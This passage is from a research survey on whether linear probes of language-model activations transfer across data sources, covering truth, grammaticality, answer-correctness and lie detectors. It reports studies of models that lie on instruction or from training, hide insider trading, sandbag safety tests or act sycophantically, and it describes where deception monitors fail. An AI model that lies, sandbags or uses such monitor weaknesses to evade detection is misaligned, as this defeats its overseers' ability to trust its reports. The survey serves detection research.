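*Represented but misread* (2026) supports the view that the result depends on the model, and shows that it can change while the model's size stays the same. The paper compares OLMo 2 and Apertus before and after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example answers. It measures d′, the gap between the average probe scores of true and false statements in units of their standard deviation. Before fine-tuning, a probe trained on simple statements scored false negated statements higher on average than true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. After fine-tuning, the values were +0.69 and +3.05. Other probes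 decoded the truth of the negated statements perfectly at both stages, so fine-tuning changed how that information lined up with the direction for simple statements rather than adding the information.

Bao and colleagues are therefore right that the same training procedure can fail in one model and succeed in another, but they go too far in concluding that only capable models have a consistent truth direction. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, a single direction separates true from false in both affirmative and negated statements, even though the probe trained on affirmative statements fails badly. Models seem to differ in how much of the difference between true and false affirmative statements lies along that direction.

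### Attributes that cross group boundaries

Success on held-out groups extends the availability claim. If a probe works on each country when that country is held out, the experimenter can say that the readout works for countries it was not trained on, within her source and the range of countries she tested. She can also rule out any explanation that requires training examples from the held-out country, such as a separate number learned for each country. If all the held-out groups lay between training groups, the claim covers only interpolation.

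Holding out whole groups can't rule out a nuisance attribute that works the same way in every group. In another of Barenholtz's tests, a language model wrote stories about characters feeling one of 12 emotions, under instructions never to use the emotion's name or its synonyms. Barenholtz held out 25 of the 100 story topics. Averaged word vectors still distinguished each emotion from the others with a mean AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. A direction computed from the emotion's name alone, with no training stories, reached 0.75 to 0.80. Holding out topics did not remove the words that reveal the emotion, because stories about grief share vocabulary whether they are set in a hospital or at a railway station.

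A truth probe would also pass this test if it detected one of the properties that Levinstein and Herrmann list, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online. Holding out negated sentences rules out "true and contains no negation" but not these properties, because the researchers could confidently label the statements in every group.

Failure on a held-out group is evidence against the claim that the probe tracks the concept, since truth applies to negated sentences as much as to affirmative ones. It does not show that the model lacks the information, or even that no single direction would work for both groups. A score well below chance is more useful than one at chance, because it shows that the probe tracks a feature whose relation to the label is reversed in the held-out group. For negation, the score suggested that this feature was whether the words belong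 together, which an experimenter can separate from truth by including both affirmative and negated sentences in the training data.

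## Inputs from a different source

An experimenter who holds out every statement about France has still written the test statements herself and labelled them by the same rule as the training statements. If she tends to pick obscure cities for her false statements, the probe can rely on a city's obscurity as easily for France as for the countries in the training set. To rule this out, she has to test the probe on statements that someone else collected.

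A data source is held out if the researcher used none of its inputs to train the probe or to choose among probes. Using even a small sample from the source to pick the layer means it is no longer held out.

### What can differ between two sources

Sources can differ in several respects at once. The table gives examples for the truth probe.

| Respect | Training source | Test source |
|---|---|---|
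| Topic | Cities | Chemical elements |
| Wording | "Paris is in France" | "You'll find Paris in France" |
| Language | English | Russian |
| Author | The experimenter | A textbook writer or a language model |
| Origin of the reply | Text that the experimenter inserts | Text that the probed model generates |
| Context | No instructions | An instruction to play a conspiracy theorist |
| Labelling rule | Is the statement false? | Does the model believe it is false? |

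Researchers often use prefilling, which means inserting a reply into a conversation as if the model had written it. This gives them matched true and false replies, but the model might never have produced the false ones, and its activations may differ between text it would write and text it would not.

Two datasets with different names may be very similar. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* trains probes for sycophancy on conversations in which a professor states a belief about, say, a city or a Spanish word, and the model agrees or disagrees. The "out-of-distribution" test keeps this format, with one-line replies that repeat or correct the professor's belief, and changes only the topic, to arithmetic. This is closer to holding out a group than to testing on a new source. The best probe's AUROC fell from 0.976 to 0.879. The same paper trains probes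 to recognise high-stakes situations from single messages written by a language model, then tests them on real conversations with several turns, where every probe's AUROC fell by 0.20 to 0.28.

### When the labelling rule changes

A new labelling rule changes what the probe has to detect. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a statement as a lie only if it is false and the model believes it to be false. Suppose someone trains a model to claim that the sky is green. This false claim is a lie only if the model still believes the sky is blue. The training may instead have changed the model's belief, or produced a reflex with no belief behind it.

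By contrast, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, count a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie. If the model plays a flat-earther and says the Earth is flat, they call this a lie even if the role has changed what the model believes, for the practical reason that the user reads the same falsehood either way. Cooney and colleagues' rule would exclude the reply if the role had changed the belief.

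*Probing and Steering* uses the word "deception" for two test sets that differ in a similar way. In AI Liar, paired honest and deceptive examples have the same question and reply but different background information. In Roleplaying, they have the same background and question but different replies. The training data resembles AI Liar because it pairs the opening words of the same true fact with an instruction to be honest or deceptive. In Llama-3.1-8B, four of the five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on AI Liar, but the best probe on Roleplaying reached only 0.706.

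A probe that detected only whether the background contains a motive to deceive could get a perfect score on AI Liar. It would score exactly 0.5 on Roleplaying, because the honest and deceptive replies there have the same background. The two datasets therefore test different things, and averaging their results into one score for "deception" would be misleading.

### What a successful transfer rules out

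Suppose the truth probe's score is the sum of three parts:

score = cT + aA + sS

Here T is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. A is an artefact, a by-product of how someone built the dataset, that predicts the label only in the training source, such as the experimenter's choice of obscure cities. S is an artefact that both sources share. In the training source, A and S always equal T. In the test source, S still equals T, but A is +1 or −1 at random. The average score of true statements in the test source then exceeds that of false ones by

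2c + 2s

because A averages out. If the probe relied only on A, the gap would be zero. A successful transfer therefore shows that the probe relies on something both sources share, and it rules out artefacts peculiar to the training source as the whole explanation. It doesn't show how much of the gap comes from truth and how much from S.

To separate them, the experimenter needs a source in which S is reversed (S = −T). The gap then becomes 2c − 2s. With c = 1 and s = 2, the gap is 6 when S agrees with truth and −2 when it is reversed. The same probe would transfer well to the first source and rank false statements above true ones in the second.

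### An instruction that gives away the label

Von Klinski and colleagues found an artefact of this kind in the system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. They asked three models 1,486 yes-or-no questions, once with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and once with a prompt assigning a role whose beliefs contradict the facts. The 15 roles included an astrologer, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. They kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly as the assistant and incorrectly in the role.

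In the resulting data, every true reply follows the assistant prompt and every false one follows a role prompt. Several earlier lie detectors were trained on data with the same property, because their designers produced the lies by telling the model to be dishonest. A probe that only detects an unusual system prompt could therefore do well on both kinds of data.

To remove the clue, von Klinski and colleagues inserted both replies after the role's system prompt. The table shows the AUROC of six probes on Llama 3.3 70B. In the compliance test, the model has to give the answer to a sum, such as 7 + 6, in square brackets. The choice is between a correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", and a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]".

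| Probe's training data | Original prompts | Role prompt for both | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Scenarios with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after honest and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false statements after the same request | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
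| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false statements, plus instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

When both replies followed the role prompt, the scores fell by 0.12 to 0.57 in the first three rows, where the training prompts predict the label. They hardly changed in the next two rows, where the training prompts don't predict it. We would expect this pattern if the system prompt had raised the scores in the first three rows.

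However, the change affected more than the system prompt. In the original data, the true reply was also the more probable one in 83% of pairs. With the role prompt, the true reply became unlikely and went against the instruction. The first five probes all scored below chance on the compliance test, which suggests that obedience matters too. Yet the fourth and fifth had the lowest compliance scores and still performed well with the role prompts, so an artefact can dominate a probe's scores in one source and have little effect in another.

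The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data includes questions such as whether oxygen has the symbol O, asked after an instruction to always answer "No". Each possible answer is labelled as correct or incorrect. The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, because this data separates truth from obedience. The 0.976 on the roles is better evidence, because the training data contains no roles. The probe's AUROC on the roles was at least 0.900 in all three models.

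They also tested whether probes track how probable a reply is or what a character believes. In Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on these tests and on the compliance test, but scored 0.171 when both replies followed the role prompt. At least one other influence must therefore affect the probe's scores, and nobody has identified it yet.

### Grammaticality across datasets and languages

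The best evidence of transfer comes from a study of grammar. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), Wang, Qiu and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books and corrupted a copy of each by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained linear probes to tell the originals from the corrupted copies in six language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. They chose which layer to probe using only this synthetic data.

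They then tested the probes on three English benchmarks, whose errors are much subtler. One pair in BLiMP is "The cats licked themselves" and "The cats licked itself". Depending on the model, the AUROC was about 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP, 0.75 to 0.82 on CoLA and 0.57 to 0.69 on SyntaxGym. The probability that the model gives to a sentence predicted grammaticality less well on all three, with an AUROC no higher than 0.70. The author, the wording and the type of error all changed, and the labelling rule changed from "someone corrupted this sentence" to "this sentence is ungrammatical".

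Transfer was much better in the other direction. Probes trained on BLiMP had an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98 on the corrupted sentences. These high scores may be due more to an easy test than to the probes, since five shuffled words are easier to detect than one wrong pronoun. The same may be true of brain decoders tested on the cleaner of two datasets.

The English probes also worked to some extent in other languages. In Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 0.83 for Swedish, 0.73 for Dutch, 0.67 for Chinese and 0.65 for Russian. An artefact of English spelling or vocabulary could hardly produce these scores.

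But ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable in every language, so probability could be an artefact that all these sources share. *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) tested this in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. It used a simple probe whose weights are the average activation for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones.

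In one test, the probes were trained on the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones. If they had relied on probability, reversing its usual link with grammaticality should have sharply reduced their accuracy. Instead, average accuracy changed by between −3.2 and +6.1 percentage points, depending on the model.

They also trained probes on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested them on BLiMP's 67 datasets, each of which covers one kind of error. They counted a transfer as successful if accuracy was significantly higher, by at least five percentage points, than for probes trained on shuffled labels. The share of datasets with successful transfer ranged from 13% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

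In another experiment, each probe was trained on one BLiMP dataset and tested on the others. Because BLiMP is a single benchmark, each test dataset is a held-out group rather than a new source. Probes trained on one kind of error usually worked on other kinds, especially in larger models. Excluding tests on the same kind of error as in training lowered the average success rate by only 2.2 points.

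Li and Kim also tested whether the probes detect sentences that are odd in other ways. Probes trained on grammar transferred to datasets about other kinds of grammatical error in 56% of cases, and to datasets about properties such as plausibility, truth and vividness in 11%. Accuracy fell by an average of only 1.1 points when all the test sentences, both grammatical and ungrammatical, were implausible.

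These controls support a concept claim fairly well, because they directly test the most likely artefacts. The transfer itself is modest. Even in the five models with the strongest results, the average accuracy in English was about 67%. In other languages, the success rate barely fell for two Llama models but dropped sharply for OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

### Correct reasoning in mathematics and logic

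Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an answer is correct. A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it replies, and often reaches several intermediate answers. The researchers split this text into pieces that each contain one answer, used another language model to compare that answer with the true one, and trained a small neural network on the activation at the end of each piece. In many cases, the best version was a linear probe.

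They used three sets of mathematics problems and one of logic puzzles. GSM8K has school-level word problems, MATH has harder problems, and AIME has problems from a difficult competition. KnowLogic has multiple-choice logic questions. The table gives results for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the AUROC first in each cell and the expected calibration error (ECE) second.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
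|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 | 0.69, 0.25 | 0.56, 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83, 0.04 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.76, 0.28 | 0.63, 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77, 0.17 | 0.74, 0.19 | 0.81, 0.31 | 0.67, 0.07 |

The ECE measures whether the probe's probabilities are realistic. If the probe gives 100 answers a probability of about 0.8, about 80 of them should be correct. To calculate the ECE, the researcher sorts the predictions into bins by their probability and computes

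ECE = Σ (n_b / N) |p_b − q_b|

where bin b contains n_b of the N answers, p_b is their average predicted probability and q_b is the share that are correct. An ECE of 0.31 means that the predictions are off by 31 percentage points on average.

Transfer between GSM8K and MATH worked well by both measures. From logic to mathematics, the probe still ranked answers fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.81, but its probabilities were badly off. Zhang and colleagues conclude that transfer between the two subjects isn't stable. The ranking is enough to pick the most promising of several answers, but unrealistic probabilities are a serious problem if the model's reasoning is stopped once the predicted probability is high enough. Zhang and colleagues used a probe in this way, which shortened the text by up to 24% without losing accuracy.

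Probes trained on mathematics scored much lower on logic, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.63, but the probe trained on logic itself reached only 0.67, which is 0.04 above the MATH probe. A transfer score is hard to interpret without the score of a probe trained on the test source, because a low score may be partly due to the source itself. In multiple-choice questions, for instance, a model can reach the right answer by luck.

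The four sources also have a lot in common, because one model wrote all the reasoning and another labelled all of it by the same procedure. If the model that wrote the reasoning tends to say that a check has succeeded after a correct answer, a probe could detect that habit in both mathematics and logic. The successful transfers rule out features peculiar to one set of problems, but they don't rule out a writing habit common to all four sources.

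### Lies told on instruction and lies from training

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained lie detectors for Llama 3.3 70B. They trained the best-known of these probes on true facts that followed an instruction to be honest or dishonest, as in the first row of the earlier table. To keep the probe from responding to the fact itself, they left out the last five tokens of each sentence, so that the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely.

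The test scenarios looked quite different. In some, the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately did badly on a safety test. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AUROC was above 0.96 in such scenarios. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues found that the published code had set this threshold from the scores of single tokens instead of whole replies. When they corrected this, the detection rate fell to 73.2%. The correction doesn't affect the AUROC.

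In all these scenarios, the lies came from the situation described in the prompt. Cooney and colleagues wanted to know whether detectors also work when lying comes from training. They first gave a model a system prompt describing a secret that it should act on but deny having, such as a belief that the user is female. They collected its reasoning and replies, then trained the model on them without the system prompt. This produced 13 models with seven kinds of secret, based on Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

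To check that the models held these beliefs, the researchers kept only replies whose written reasoning mentioned the belief. They also tested the belief on unfamiliar tasks, such as translating "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, where the adjective shows the speaker's gender. Among the models with a secret about gender, Qwen 3.5 acted on it in 60% of such tasks and Qwen 3.6 in 78%. In an earlier version of this experiment by other researchers, the model trained to believe that the user was female assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

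The table compares these lies with prompted lies about trivia in the original models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on lies and on honest replies. One detector uses the model's probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions, asked after each reply, instead of its activations.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
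|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest/dishonest instruction probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction probe was almost useless on the trained models when measured by balanced accuracy, although its AUROC was still 0.75. Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold using ordinary replies to unrelated requests, and it did not suit the new data. Even the best possible threshold would leave many errors at an AUROC of 0.75.

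Training does not explain the whole drop. When Cooney and colleagues used the original system prompts to make untrained models keep the secrets about gender, the instruction probe and the unrelated questions again had balanced accuracy near chance. Lies about what the model knows about the user seem to be hard for these two detectors to catch, whether the model was trained or prompted to tell them. The "Did you lie?" probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on the prompted secrets, so training is the more likely cause of its drop.

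The comparison also favours the prompted lies because Cooney and colleagues chose each probe's layer and settings using separate examples of prompted lies about trivia from the same test set. By the strict definition, only the trained models provide a held-out source.

A fourth detector, a language model that reads the suspect model's reasoning, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. But Cooney and colleagues had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, which made the detector's task easier. This problem is hard to avoid, because testing a lie detector requires some other way to establish what the model believes.

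### Different kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues asked whether a better instruction could produce a lie detector that works everywhere. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B, using the same true facts each time but many different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions. Some pairs each targeted one of 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, bluffing or forgery. They tested the probes on ten datasets of the model's own replies.

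With the instructions that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had used, the AUROC ranged from 0.374 to 0.984, with an average of 0.689. The best single probe raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe separately for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but this figure is inflated because they chose the probes by their test scores. (They had also selected the single probe using examples from three of the ten datasets, so for that probe only the other seven were held-out sources.)

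Two further checks suggest that some of the gain from targeting is real. A targeted probe chosen on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On new data generated for each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the original one in 12 of 16 cases, but was among the top three in only eight.

Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the labels were linearly readable in nearly every source. Artefacts of each dataset may have contributed to these scores.

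The score of 0.374 came from questions that pressured the model to lie about facts it knew. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, but it admits that Boeing knew about software problems before two crashes. The original probe flagged this honest reply as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may classify honest replies as deceptive when the model's role requires it to lie. This is consistent with the compliance test, in which the same kind of probe scored 0.170 on a different model.

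Natarajan and colleagues show that a high score on one dataset called "deception" is a poor guide to the score on another. Their title, *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, is a little stronger than the evidence, because they trained all their probes in the same way, on two classes separated only by the instructions and not by the truth of the reply. Von Klinski and colleagues changed the training method and got a single probe that worked for all 15 of their roles, though every test used the same labelling rule.

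### How the models compare with current ones

Many of these results come from old or small models. The grammar studies used models with at most 14 billion parameters, none of them trained as chatbots. Much of the work on lie detection relies on Llama 3.3 70B, which dates from 2024. Cooney and colleagues cite a ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that places that model below Qwen 3.5 2B, a newer reasoning model with about one thirty-fifth as many parameters.

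Prompted lies seem easier to detect in more capable models. Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and all four tended to do better on the more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71. A comparison between two other papers is consistent with this. The best probe in *Probing and Steering* for an 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.706 on Roleplaying, while Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reached 0.964 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

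No comparable trend is available for lies that come from training, because Cooney and colleagues studied those in only two closely related models. None of these studies include the strongest current models. Their developers keep the weights private, so outside researchers cannot record the activations that a probe needs.

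## What a failed transfer shows

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict how well an essay's writer knows a foreign language. They used 6,049 essays in seven languages, drawn from nine collections, or corpora. Each essay had a level on the Common European Framework, from A1 for beginners to C for advanced learners. They ran the essays through seven embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, and trained five kinds of probe on the activations.

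They scored the probes with the quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared error expected by chance)

Errors are in levels, and the chance figure comes from pairing the predictions with the true levels at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The baseline used only the length of the essay and the average length of its sentences and words.

| Predictor | Test essays from the training corpora | Test corpus left out of training |
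|---|---|---|
| Probes, average | 0.587 | 0.379 |
| Length baseline | 0.446 | 0.336 |

On a new corpus, the probes were barely better than the baseline. Using larger models or nonlinear probes did not solve the problem. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned properties of the corpora, such as language and topic, and that the models do not straightforwardly encode proficiency in a form common to all languages.

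The corpora's statistics support the conclusion about the probes. In the Italian corpus, only two of 806 essays are above B1, while in one of the English corpora about three quarters are. A probe that recognised only the corpus, and guessed its average level rounded to the nearest whole level, would reach a kappa of about 0.23 on the nine corpora combined. It would lose the advantage of recognising the corpus when tested on one it had never seen.

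The conclusion about the models is harder to defend, because kappa can be low even when a probe ranks the essays correctly. If half the essays in a corpus are at A2 and half at B1, which is nearly true of the Italian one, and the probe rates every essay one level too high, the ranking is perfect. But the mean squared error is 1 and the error expected by chance is 1.5, so kappa is 0.33. The levels may also mean different things in different corpora. In one corpus they came from the course the learner was attending, and in another from 37 judges who compared essays in pairs.

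### Six explanations and their tests

A probe that works on one data source may fail on another for at least six reasons, and more than one may apply at once.

| Explanation | Test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold has shifted | Keep the weights and reset only the threshold, using labelled examples from the new source | Accuracy recovers; AUROC was high all along |
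| A linear probe can't read the label in the new source | Train a new probe on the new source | The new probe fails too |
| The labelling rule has changed | Relabel a sample of the new source by the old rule | The original probe agrees with the new labels |
| The probe relies on a cue specific to its training source | Retrain it on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label | The retrained probe transfers |
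| Two labels were aliased in training | Score the probe against the other label, then retrain it with examples on which the two differ | The original probe may fit the other label; the retrained one fits the intended label |
| Each source has its own direction | Train on several sources and test on one left out | Only probes that have trained on the new source succeed |

Aliasing is the extreme case of a misleading cue, in which the cue and the label agree on every training example. A researcher then has to collect new examples where they disagree. If the training data already contains even a few such examples, she can give them more weight instead.

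The test for separate directions is the least conclusive, because a probe that relies on cues would fail it too. A researcher can argue for separate directions only after ruling out the other explanations. For the proficiency probes, she could start by measuring the rank correlation within each left-out corpus and training a separate probe on each corpus alone.

### Threshold or ranking?

Resetting a probe's threshold changes its accuracy but not its AUROC, so comparing the two measures shows whether the ranking has survived. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) call the failure threshold shift if the ranking survives and ranking collapse if it doesn't. They trained probes to detect hazardous requests to two models that take both a photograph and a text, then tested each probe on a benchmark it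 had not been trained on.

The thresholds had been set to flag 5% of harmless requests, but on the new benchmark some probes flagged as many as 79.5%. Resetting the thresholds on the new benchmark's harmless requests brought this rate to between 4.2% and 5.1% in all 16 combinations of model, layer and direction of transfer. This was bound to happen, because the rate was measured on the same requests used to set the thresholds. But the probes then caught only 6.4% to 14.4% of hazardous requests on average, when flagging requests at random would catch 5%. Probes trained on the new benchmark caught 34.4% to 88.9%. The transferred probes' AUROCs were only 0.48 to 0.67, so no threshold could have made them work well.

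In other experiments, the threshold caused most of the failure. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) describes probes that detect whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Resetting the threshold without changing the weights raised their balanced accuracy on new scenarios to about 0.9. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a model watching a video has seen enough to answer a question. Where the share of positive examples had changed, accuracy was 23 percentage points lower with the old threshold than with the best possible one, and eight labelled videos were enough to recover 93% of the loss.

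However, the recovered accuracy was unimpressive. Most of the new examples were negative, so always answering "not ready" came within three points of the accuracy at the best possible threshold. The AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.76 are better evidence that some of the ranking transferred.

Whether to reset a probe's threshold for new data depends on the claim being tested. *Latent Undertow* (2026) tests probes on 29 datasets, each left out of training in turn, and keeps the threshold at 0.5 because a deployed probe would have no labelled examples of new data. This is the right test for a safety monitor, but a shifted threshold matters much less for a claim about what a model represents, because the direction still orders the inputs correctly.

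### Readable, but not by this probe

If a probe trained on the new source succeeds, the label is linearly readable there. This was the case for nine of Natarajan and colleagues' ten deception datasets. However, the new probe may be using artefacts of its own source.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, examined whether the original training data could have produced a better probe. They trained a probe for Llama-3.1-8B on role-playing scenarios and tested it on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. The probe's AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.869 for a probe trained on sandbagging.

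They then split the activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most, and searched for a small set that would let a probe trained only on role-playing do well on sandbagging. With about 14 components, the AUROC rose to 0.832. On reports that conceal insider trading, the same method raised it from 0.706 to 0.929.

The search could have produced a good score even if the two sources had nothing in common, because it used labels from the new source to choose the components. Among 100 unrelated components, about half would point the same way in both sources by chance, and the search would keep the most useful of those. Yoo and Skapars tested on sandbagging examples that the search had not used, but this doesn't prevent the problem. The good score therefore may not mean that the role-playing data contained a transferable direction that ordinary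 training missed. Yoo and Skapars present the result as an upper limit on transfer rather than an estimate of it.

Their other method is more convincing because it used no data from the new sources. They showed a language model the training examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, then asked it to describe the component and rate how well the contrast would carry over to other settings. A probe restricted to the 19 top-rated components reached 0.881 on insider-trading reports, but only 0.662 on sandbagging. So, at least for insider trading, much of the failure came from the direction learned in training.

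### The truthfulness spectrum

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tried to explain why truth probes transfer well in some studies and badly in others. They propose that a model has many truth directions, some of which work in nearly every domain, some in several and some in only one. A probe trained on one domain may combine all three kinds.

Their main datasets cover five types of truth:

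- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- logical, such as a valid inference
- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- ethical, in which the model judges whether an action is wrong.

They added two kinds of lying. For sycophantic lying, they asked Llama 3.3 70B science questions, then repeated the questions with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a particular answer. A reply counts as a lie if the model drops its original answer to agree with the expert. In the honest examples, the expert prefers the model's original answer, so the model agrees with the expert whether it is lying or honest.

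For what they call expectation-inverted lying, they put true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be dishonest. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user expects falsehoods. They also used three existing deception tests: insider trading, sandbagging and role-playing.

Within each of the ten domains, probes had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes trained on one of the five types of truth worked well on the other four, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. A single probe trained on all ten domains did about as well on each as the best individual probe.

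The inverted labels make part of this failure hard to interpret. A probe that tracked only whether a statement is true would score near 0 on them, rather than the observed 0.55. The labels also match obedience in both settings. The factual statements follow the request "Please tell me a fact", so a true statement obeys the user. With the inverted labels, a false statement obeys the instruction to be dishonest. A probe for obedience could therefore succeed in both settings, and von Klinski and colleagues found this confusion in most of the lie detectors they tested. Obedience could not explain success on sycophantic lying, where the user makes the same request in both cases.

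Sycophancy became more separate during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into a chatbot. Probes trained on four types of truth (all but the ethical one) had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base version of the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.62 in the chatbot version. These probes had a stronger penalty on their weights than the main ones, and the Qwen models showed the same change only with the stronger penalty. So the failure on sycophancy depends on both how developers trained the model and how the researchers trained the probe.

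### Predicting transfer

Ying and colleagues found that a measure of similarity between two probes' weights predicts transfer almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_A·Σw_B / √((w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Ordinary cosine similarity leaves out Σ, so it gives equal importance to thousands of directions in which the activations hardly vary. Its R² was 0.56.

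They leave the reason for the close fit to future work, but the formula explains much of it. The measure divides the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test examples by the product of the scores' standard deviations, so it is the correlation between the scores. Probe B was trained on the test domain and is nearly perfect there, so its scores closely track the labels. A probe whose scores correlate with B's will therefore also tend to predict the labels well.

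The measure can't predict transfer to a new source, because it requires a probe trained on that source. A researcher with enough labelled data to train that probe could test the original probe on the same data.

### What joint training can prove

The probe trained on all ten domains succeeded, and Ying and colleagues conclude from this that domain-general truth directions exist and that training on single domains fails to find them. But joint training can succeed even if the domains have nothing in common.

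Suppose activations have two entries. In domain A, true statements are at (1, 0) and false ones at (−1, 0). In domain B, true statements are at (0, 1) and false ones at (0, −1). The table gives the AUROC of three probes.

| Weights | Training data | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | A | 1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | B | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | A and B | 1 | 1 |

Ying and colleagues found a similar pattern for sycophantic lying, where transfer between domains was poor but results after joint training were excellent. But here A varies only in the first entry and B only in the second, so the direction (1, 1) is general only in the sense that it is the sum of two unrelated features.

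The same thing can happen with more domains. Let δ_k be the average activation for true statements in domain k minus the average for false ones. A probe gives every domain the same gap between true and false if its weights w satisfy

w·δ_k = 1 for every k

Ten domains give ten equations for the 8,192 weights of a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. These equations have a solution as long as no δ_k is a weighted sum of the others. The spread of the activations around their averages may still cause errors, but a joint probe has more than enough weights to combine separate features.

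### What the erasure tests add

Ying and colleagues also trained a probe on all domains, erased its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this. The first five directions were all at right angles to one another, and each classified every domain well. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider trading.

In the two-entry example, this procedure would stop after one step. With (1, 1) erased, only (1, −1) remains, and it scores true statements above false ones in A but below them in B. The example therefore can't explain five joint directions. However, if A and B each had five features of their own, a researcher could pair each feature in A with one in B and get five joint directions at right angles, even though the domains had nothing in common. Domains do seem to have several features of their own, because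 after erasing 21 directions that worked across domains, Ying and colleagues could still find directions that were accurate in one domain and near chance in most others.

Another test gives stronger evidence that the types of truth share features. The researchers erased everything that a linear probe could use to predict one type, then retrained the probes for the other types. Each retrained probe still worked perfectly on its own type, but it now transferred to some of the others and failed completely on the rest. If the types had separate features, erasing one type's features would not affect transfer between two others. Some transfers must therefore have relied on something that the erased type also used. The original transfer among the five types also suggests shared features, because each probe had trained on only one type and could not have combined features from several.

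These results support the existence of directions shared by several domains, but not of one shared by all. When Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping directions to their results, it assigned the most capacity to sets of three to six domains. They acknowledge that the universal directions may be superpositions of domain-specific ones. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, found a similar pattern within sycophancy alone. Their five datasets formed two clusters, and probes transferred well within each cluster but poorly between them, although the test sets had only 22 to 40 examples each.

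Steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs, gave another reason to doubt the general direction. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on factual questions and measured the change in the ratio between the probability of the right answer and that of a wrong one. Domain-specific directions raised this ratio by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The effects are small, and the questions favoured directions learned from factual statements. The direction specific to sycophancy lowered the ratio even more than the general one did. Still, if the model used the general direction to decide what is true, we would expect steering along it to raise the ratio.

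### Leaving a source out

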